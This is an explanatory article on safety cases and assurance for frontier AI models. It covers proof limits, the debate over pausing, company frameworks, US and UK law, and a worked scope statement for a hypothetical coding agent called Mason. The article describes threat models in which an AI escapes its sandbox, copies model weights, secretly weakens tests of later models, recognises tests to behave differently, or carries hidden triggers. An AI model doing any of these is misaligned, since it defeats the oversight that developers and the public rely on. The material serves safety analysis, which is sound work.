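# Safety cases and assurance for AI systems whose safety is not yet proven

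## What a safety case is and why developers proceed without proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and oil platforms, usually before a decision where a mistake could do serious harm, such as whether to license a reactor. Since 2024, researchers and several AI companies have adopted the method for the most capable AI models, which companies train and use even though nobody can prove that the models will behave safely.

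A passenger lift shows how the claim, argument and evidence fit together. The owner of an office block claims that the lift can safely carry up to eight people between floors in that building. The argument is that the car can fall only if the ropes break and the emergency brake, which grips the guide rails when the car moves too fast, also fails. The evidence consists of load tests on the ropes, drop tests of the brake and an inspection log. Suppose the tests support a rate of one rope failure in a thousand years and one brake failure in a thousand attempts. If the two failures are independent, the car should fall about once in a million years. If damp in the shaft rusts both the ropes and the brake, the two rates can't simply be multiplied. A competent reviewer will therefore look for shared causes like damp before checking the arithmetic. The case covers only carrying people, so it doesn't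 show that the lift can safely move a grand piano.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, call the four parts objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing arguments that it is safe. The case also has to concern outcomes. A certificate that the lift meets the design code may be good evidence, but the owner must still explain why meeting the code means that nobody will fall. Assurance is the wider work of giving other people justified confidence in such a claim. Tenants, insurers and inspectors need this because they did not build the lift and cannot simply take the builder's word for it.

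### From nuclear plants to AI models

Regulators used to rely mainly on design rules for safety, such as a required thickness for a vessel's walls or diameter for a rope. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s called that approach into question because, as Buhl and colleagues recount, it gave companies little reason to study the safety of their own systems as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry.

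The British offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, leaked and exploded on the North Sea platform, and the explosion and fire killed 167 men. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A rule about pipe thickness would not have prevented that mistake. Cullen's 1990 report recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator, covering the management of the platform as well as its equipment. Regulations made this a legal duty in 1992.

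Many later authors borrow their wording from a British Ministry of Defence standard that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for the safety of a system in one application and one operating environment. Feakins and colleagues stress that, under this standard, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service.

Safety cases are less certain to work than their wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective, and that such evidence is hard to produce when the relevant accidents are rare. Most practitioners think the method is effective, but critics reply that an adequate case is very difficult to write and review, so a bad one gives false comfort.

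A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. Its developer makes it in a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line, so that it can take actions as well as give answers. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, often before or without public release, so the model can do work or cause damage before any customer has access to it.

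In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for using safety cases to justify decisions to deploy advanced AI, and pointed to the method's use in six British industries. Buhl and colleagues presented the argument for safety cases to companies and regulators that year. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies each company uses to manage the risks of its models.

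### What a proof would have to show

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the most developed account of what it would take to prove an AI system safe. A proof needs a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically what happens in the world when the system produces a given output. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and issues a certificate that anyone can audit. In the simplest version, if A is the AI system, M the world model and S the set of acceptable outcomes, the verifier must show that M(A(x)) lies in S for every possible input x. A weaker guarantee would limit the probability that the outcome falls outside S.

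Each component is difficult to produce for a large language model, beginning with S. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about whether some borderline cases count as harm at all. A narrower rule, that the model never gives advice it believes to be harmful, would require reliably reading the model's beliefs from its internals, which Dalrymple and colleagues regard as difficult for a black box. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts robots, for which researchers can often define safe operation, with chatbots and medical recommendations, for which the meaning of "safe" depends on the context.

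The world model is no easier to write. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller because they know the physics and control much of the environment, but a chatbot's environment is its users and whatever they go on to do. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and easy to inspect would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest that the world model can instead list a range of things people might do, and the proof must then hold for all of them. This accounts for uncertainty about what users will do, but it is a severe requirement, because very little useful advice is harmless whatever the listener does with it.

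Small errors in the world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a system proven safe over n steps will be safe in the real world. For an agent that performs 1,000 actions, with a world model that is wrong once in a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% would require an error rate of one in a million per step, and that rate would also need to be justified.

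Classical safety cases rely on a system's design. Engineers specify what each component does, list the ways it can fail and trace the consequences. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI developers cannot rely on design in this way. They train a frontier model on an objective as simple as predicting the next word, rather than writing it to a specification of its behaviour, and find out afterwards what it can do. They cannot trace a given behaviour to a component as a rail engineer traces a false signal to a relay. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model after the company has finished its assessment.

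Testing is indispensable, but it does not fill the gap. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, and users found ways past its precautions within a day of its release. An attacker can also, in principle, plant a hidden trigger in a model and make the trigger cryptographically hard to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a safety driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of completing its first million without incident. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes about three million clean miles, and the result holds only while roads and drivers stay the same. This limit is most severe for a model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it, because good results then carry no information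 about its behaviour elsewhere.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Proof can still be useful. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, and it used to take experts years. Anthropic's model Claude wrote these proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, while writing them, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

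EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, which are small test programs that feed data into a library. The proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but only for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Within those limits, a proof covers every possible input, while an ordinary test covers only the inputs it tries.

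People can trust a language model's proof even when nobody can verify the model's own behaviour, because a proof checker verifies the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it does not matter if the model invents nonsense while searching for a proof, since the checker, a small and itself verified piece of code, rejects any invalid attempt. Trust in the result depends on the checker and on the statement proved, and hardly at all on the model.

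The statement being proved deserves closer scrutiny than the proof, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus make this point in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They write for a firm that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the point, but it is sound. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. For example, a proof that a library never crashes does not show that it returns the right answers.

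Claude's proofs succeeded because the code they covered lacks the obstacles to proving things about a language model. Few people will dispute that a program should not crash, engineers have documented how the chip behaves, and compiled code consists of instructions with a defined meaning, which a neural network's weights do not have. AI developers can therefore use proofs for the ordinary software around a model, such as parts of the sandbox that confines it or the code that controls access to its weights. Dalrymple and colleagues list secure software, remote kill switches and verified sensors among the partial successes that may come early. A proof about the sandbox does not establish what the model will try to do inside it, and the 123 libraries contain no theorem about Claude's own conduct.

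### The dispute over waiting

If no one can prove that a model will behave well, the obvious course is to wait until someone can show that the next system is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two conditions for lifting the ban, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Center for AI Safety's *AI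 Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training does not give developers control over the goals a system ends up with. They say that safety methods that worked on weaker systems will get their real test on a system strong enough to resist correction, and that people will not get a second attempt. They conclude that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction.

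The call for a prohibition requires consensus among scientists, which is a weaker condition than proof, and it covers only superintelligence, not other AI tools. Someone could sign it and still want safety cases for the models that companies release this year. It does not settle how anyone would know that a particular training run was about to produce superintelligence.

The most serious difficulty with waiting is that it works only if everybody waits. A cautious company that stops alone gives up its influence and leaves the field to less cautious ones, and an agreement among states needs both a means of checking compliance and governments that want it. The first condition may also be circular, since scientists may have to study very capable systems before they can agree on how to control them. Supporters can answer much of this. The prohibition they are asking for would bind competitors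 too. States have verified promises about nuclear weapons, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit the ratification of several nuclear treaties largely to that ability. Competition may explain why a company builds a system, but it is not evidence that the system is safe. Still, advocates of an international halt admit that the political will for one does not yet exist, and a single developer cannot bring it about by declining to build these systems.

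Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers keep building powerful AI systems but equip them with quantitative guarantees from the start. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers learned part of that theory from bridges that collapsed, so the comparison also partly undercuts the proposal. Under the proposal, a verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, even if the system that produced the output remains opaque. This is an advantage over trying to prove properties of a whole neural network. In one of the paper's examples, a bioengineering agent would screen DNA and similar sequences before a laboratory makes them, verifying for each sequence whether the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

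Critics answer that the world is too complex for any model of it to support such a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is correct, though for open-ended uses the guarantee may weaken to nothing. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. That doesn't seem to follow, because an AI needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every way things could fail. People also may not be able to audit a model that works well for an AI. The strongest reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them, though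 a well-written safety case does this too.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has also narrowed the aims of its programme on guaranteed safety, which it has funded since 2024. The programme first hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Nora Ammann, who directs the programme and co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, reports in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and made cybersecurity its initial focus. A developer with a frontier model to train this winter therefore cannot count on having a gatekeeper for it, though the change does not refute the original idea.

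In practice, frontier developers proceed in steps, with varying degrees of care, and justify each step with an argument and safeguards suited to it. Buhl and colleagues illustrate one such step, though they do not claim that it would suffice. The developer argues that the model has a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths, based on tests showing that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities. The argument allows a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once developments exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Establishing such a low rate by observation alone would take some thirty million years without a disaster, so nearly all the confidence must come from reasoning about what the model can do and what would prevent it from causing such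 an event.

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, object that AI safety cases tend to appear once the model exists, and to argue that it is safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with tests such as bird strikes as one step among many. Writing the case at the end invites what the trade calls "paper safety", a document that ratifies a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, goes further. He thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. His worry is understandable, because a team that has to argue for release will look hardest for reasons that support it.

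Feakins and colleagues propose beginning earlier. A developer would identify hazards before the training run, change the training where a hazard calls for it, and collect evidence against its own claims throughout. This addresses the complaint about paperwork. It does less to address the objection Yudkowsky and Soares would press, that aviation learned from crashes and some AI failures would leave nobody in a position to learn. Defenders of small steps can reply only that a developer must take only steps where a failure would be survivable and the safeguards have been shown to work, and must stop when it can no longer make that argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen, writing that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities. Under their rule about the burden of proof, a developer without a convincing case for such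 a system has to treat it as unsafe and wait.

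## Deciding what the case must show and to whom

A developer must settle what its safety case has to show before it can judge whether the case is convincing. It does this in a scope statement, which sets out the decision the case supports, what counts as the system, where people will use it, which harms matter, how much risk is acceptable and how long the conclusion lasts. The developer should write this statement before collecting evidence, because a team that sets the scope afterwards can narrow the question to fit the results. The scope also depends on who will read the case, since a manager approving an internal tool and a state official checking legal compliance need different things from it.

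### The decision, the system and the setting

The usual decisions are whether to start a training run, let staff use the finished model, or release it. Before training there is no model to test, so the case must rest on forecasts from smaller models and on the security of the run, and it should name the points at which the developer will pause and test. Once the model exists, the developer can test it, but internal use can give it access to systems that customers never touch, such as the code that will train its successor. Release exposes the model to many strangers, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot take them back. If a case concludes only that "the model is safe to deploy", someone will eventually cite it to justify a step it did not examine.

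OpenAI has two frameworks that treat internal models differently. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework also covers agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and Europe. It applies to externally deployed models, and it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. An internal agent may therefore need a case under the first framework but not the second.

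The system boundary determines which test results count as evidence. An agent with a command line, a memory that lasts between sessions and a password for the company's servers can do things that no test of the bare model would reveal. If the case does not list these parts, the developer may use tests of a chatbot to support a claim about an agent.

The list should also include safeguards. A developer that counts a monitor as part of the system can include what it stops as evidence of safety, but must then show how often it fails and what happens when someone switches it off. Tests of a model's capabilities should usually exclude safeguards. OpenAI runs such tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. Changes around the model also matter. For example, if OpenAI lets customers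 fine-tune an existing model, it may need a new report even though the original weights are the same.

The setting covers who uses the system, for what and how much. Volume is easy to leave out, but it can change the case's conclusion. Suppose tests support a rate of one harmful action per million tasks. At 100 tasks a day, the developer should expect about one harmful action every 27 years. At 50,000 tasks a day, it should expect about 18 a year. A case that gives a rate per task without capping the number of tasks doesn't limit the total risk.

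### Which harms count

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In its Frontier Governance Framework, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would count under the second definition but not the first, so a safety case that rules out "severe harm" has to specify the threshold it uses.

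The two documents also cover different kinds of harm. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself). OpenAI removed persuasion from it in 2025, but the Frontier Governance Framework's four categories are cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release, because it thinks tests before release are poorly suited to this harm.

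Some harms a developer should care about fit neither list. An agent might delete a customer's records and cost that customer $40 million. It might also quietly weaken the tests that the company will run on its next model. Weakening the tests would cause no immediate deaths and might not produce an identifiable incident, but it could do more damage than anything else the agent was in a position to do. A good scope statement names the harms the case leaves out, so that readers don't assume they are covered.

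### How much risk is acceptable

Developers can set the limit by how likely a harm is or by what a model can do, which is called a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic technical background, in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a human. At that point OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, similarly uses "critical capability levels" to mark abilities that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against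 it. Reaching one can lead to a review of the safety case before release.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm, taking safeguards and circumstances into account. The case that Buhl and colleagues sketched uses such a threshold, limiting the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people to one in ten million per year.

Capability thresholds are popular because a developer can test for an ability before anyone comes to harm, whereas nobody has good data on the frequency of AI-assisted epidemics. But the risk depends on more than the model's abilities. A model that could help make a pathogen is far less dangerous in a locked laboratory than on a public website. A model just below the threshold isn't harmless either, since somebody set the threshold using a judgement about risk that they may never have written down. It seems best to use a risk threshold to define what is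 acceptable and a capability threshold to determine when the developer has to do the harder analysis of risk.

OpenAI does not put a number on acceptable risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards, must fall within "acceptable levels", with appropriate safety margins. OpenAI has applied some margin in practice by treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Still, two reviewers could agree on every fact about a model and disagree about whether to accept the risk, and neither document provides a way to resolve the disagreement. The people who decide on the launch would then also set the standard, probably shortly before the planned launch date.

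A developer must also choose between limiting the total risk and limiting only the risk its own model adds. Suppose 20 novices a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 1% chance with a capable model's help. The expected number of successes a year is 0.02 without the model and 0.2 with it. If safeguards deny help to nine in ten novices, the expected number is 0.038, so the model adds 0.018. But suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards. All 20 novices can use that one, so the expected number is 0.2 whatever the developer does, and its own model adds nothing even without safeguards.

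The reasoning is valid for one developer but can fail for several. Two companies could each cite the other's model to show that their own adds no risk, even though together they have raised the risk tenfold. OpenAI allows itself a limited version of the argument. It may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but standards could still decline slowly if the least careful company keeps lowering its own and everyone else follows while staying slightly stricter.

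Fixing the baseline is a partial remedy. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were in wide use, so models released since then do not raise the baseline. Similarly, California's legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get elsewhere only if the source is "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

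### How long the conclusion lasts

A conclusion about a model can become false even if the model doesn't change, because users find better prompts and engineers build better tools around it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. A safety case without an end date will stay in use long after anyone has checked its assumptions.

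Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the risk reports for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. If that launch slips, the old report could remain in place for some time. A scope statement needs an expiry date as well as a list of events that end the case early, because gradual changes may not trigger any of those events.

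### What the law requires

Some of these choices are no longer the developer's alone. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

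California and New York share a definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in share value does not count as damage.

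Both states define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train one. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them.

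| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties on these models since August 2025, fines since August 2026, under the Act as adopted |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Main documents | Public safety framework; public report on each new frontier model; quarterly summary to the state on risks from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement that the developer renews at least every two years | Safety and security framework; report on each model |
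| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

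In California, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles incidents. It must cover decisions to release a model and to use it extensively inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. The developer sends its summaries on internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and these are exempt from public records requests. A developer may need three versions of one case, for the public, for the state and for its own files.

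The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring counts too, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose weights were stolen without injury to anyone might therefore owe the state no report, but its own safety case should still treat the theft as a serious failure.

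New York's law differs from California's in small ways that could matter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and it allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write further rules. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Before the act took effect, the legislature passed a 2026 amendment that lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

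Neither state sets an acceptable level of risk. California lets the developer set the thresholds and can then fine it for failing to comply with its own framework. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that companies hold much of the technical knowledge and that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, so the state should let companies design their own practices, make them disclose the evidence and give public bodies the power to check it. They regard SB 53 as a first step and say that California has yet to settle several questions, including how detailed the frameworks must be. That question deserves priority, because a company can hardly break a vague promise. The maximum fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and it is negligible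 for the largest developers. The law probably works mainly by making companies put commitments in writing, so that employees, journalists and courts can hold them to those commitments.

### What the training threshold catches

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Those models are not frontier models under the definition in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

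A company that trains a model below the line can still have duties under SB 53. If it has trained even one model above the line, it is a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough it must publish a framework. But the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries on internal use and the duty to report incidents all concern frontier models. For models below the line, SB 53 encourages incident reports but does not require them. The whistleblower protections are broader because they refer to foundation models of any size. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore have legal protection when reporting a catastrophic danger from a model that the company itself does not have to report on.

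Small differences in how computation is counted can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning also counts, and if it adds 15%, the total rises to about 1.04 × 10²⁶, just over. Neither state's definition mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so it is unclear whether any of the larger model's computation counts towards the smaller model's total. Better training methods also let developers match a model above the threshold while staying below it. If efficiency tripled every year, matching a model that needed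 10²⁶ operations would take about a ninth of that two years later.

Legislators still had reason to choose computation, because a company can estimate it before training begins and so learn in advance which duties will apply. It discovers a model's abilities only after training. But outsiders can't easily check the figure, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. Under SB 53, it must consider how early, how simply and how verifiably a company can tell whether it is covered. Lowering the threshold to the European figure of 10²⁵ would cover many more models, and the revenue test would still spare small companies most of the work, but the new threshold would also become outdated.

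A developer should decide whether a model needs a safety case based on what the model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already works this way, and OpenAI notes that the framework does not depend on computing thresholds set in law.

### Britain's missing rules

Britain has no law that sets a framework for frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps, the first being that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are not defined. The committee also found that the state lacks statutory powers to access models and to restrict or halt their deployment. Nobody independently verifies safety claims, and developers have no duty to prove safety before release or to report incidents.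 The MPs judged controls on internal deployment, training and containment to be insufficient, along with liability and redress, protection for whistleblowers, and safeguards for irreversible releases.

On the first gap, the committee's answer differs from California's. It holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This is persuasive for harms that would fall mainly on people who never agreed to the risk, but it is a lot to ask of a government, which would have to choose an actual figure. Twelve days after the committee's report, Andy Burnham called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Developers could not use that principle as a threshold in a safety case until someone had defined control and decided how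 small a chance of losing it is tolerable. Until a government does so, a developer in Britain has to choose and defend its own limit.

### A scope statement for a coding agent

Suppose an AI company called Larkfield wants its engineers to use an agent called Mason, which runs on the company's newest model. Mason would carry out up to 10,000 tasks a day for six months, or about 1.8 million tasks. If Larkfield accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that Mason copies model weights out of the company in that time, the average risk per task must stay below about 1 in 1.8 billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 5.4 billion tasks without a failure, or nearly 1,500 years at 10,000 tasks a day. Most of the argument will therefore depend on what Mason can reach, so the scope statement has to specify this.

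| Item | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether 400 named engineers may use Mason from 1 February to 31 July 2027. The case does not support releasing Mason to customers, giving it new permissions or training a successor. |
| System | Model version 4.2 with fixed weights, a command line, copies of the code repositories and a memory that Larkfield wipes after each task. The system includes the sandbox, the monitor and the rule that two engineers approve every change. Mason has no access to the internet, stored weights, live customer systems or the monitor's settings. |
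| Setting | Larkfield's own offices and servers, for writing and testing code, including code for training and safety tests. Mason performs at most 10,000 tasks a day. |
| Harms covered | Mason copies weights out of the company; Mason secretly alters the training or testing of a later model; Mason attacks an outside computer; Mason destroys data at a cost above $5 million; any other event that meets California's definition of catastrophic risk. |
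| Harms left out | Ordinary bugs that reviewers miss, effects on engineers' jobs and skills, and theft of the weights by outsiders without Mason's involvement. A separate security case covers theft. |
| Acceptable risk | Over the six months, below 1 in 100,000 for an event that meets California's definition, below 1 in 1,000 for each of the first three harms, and below 1 in 50 for destroyed data. These are total risks, with no discount for what other companies' agents do. The board set them before the tests began. |
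| Validity | The case expires on 31 July 2027. It ends earlier if Larkfield changes the weights, tools or permissions, if use exceeds the daily limit, if the monitor fails for more than one hour while Mason is working, or if Mason gets around any restriction. |
| Legal position | Larkfield is a large frontier developer because of an earlier model and its revenue. Training version 4.2 took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it is not a frontier model in California or New York. Larkfield will apply its published framework to it anyway. |
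| Readers | The head of research, who makes the decision; an internal review team and one outside reviewer, who see everything; the board, which sees the full argument; and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives a voluntary summary every three months. |

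## Building the argument

Larkfield's scope statement allows a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 that Mason copies model weights out of the company within six months. No test measures that probability directly, so Larkfield has to break the claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by a test, a log or a calculation. At each step it also has to explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

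### From one claim to several

Larkfield can break the claim down by the routes the weights could take. Mason might escape from its sandbox and reach the servers that store them. It might also write code that copies the weights, which would work only if engineers approved the code and ran it on a machine with access to them. Larkfield gives each route a share of the permitted risk and keeps a share for routes nobody has thought of.

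| Claim for the six months | Permitted probability of failure | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason does not reach the stored weights from its sandbox | 0.0003 | The sandbox has no network path to the weights, and creating one would take two separate software flaws | Network scans; a month of attempts by hired attackers to break out |
| No approved code written by Mason copies the weights out | 0.0005 | Two engineers read every change, and machines that can read the weights cannot send large files outside | The share of deliberately planted malicious changes that reviewers caught; traffic logs |
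| Mason does not get the weights out in any other way | 0.0001 | A separate team searched for further routes and found only minor ones | The team's list; records of incidents at other companies |

The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. If each claim holds within its limit, the total risk is therefore at most 0.0009, whether or not the routes are independent. The last row deserves the most suspicion because Larkfield has assumed, with no measurement to support it, that all the routes it failed to find are together only an eighth as dangerous as the two it has studied and guarded. The figure is a judgement, but a reviewer can dispute it because it appears in the table.

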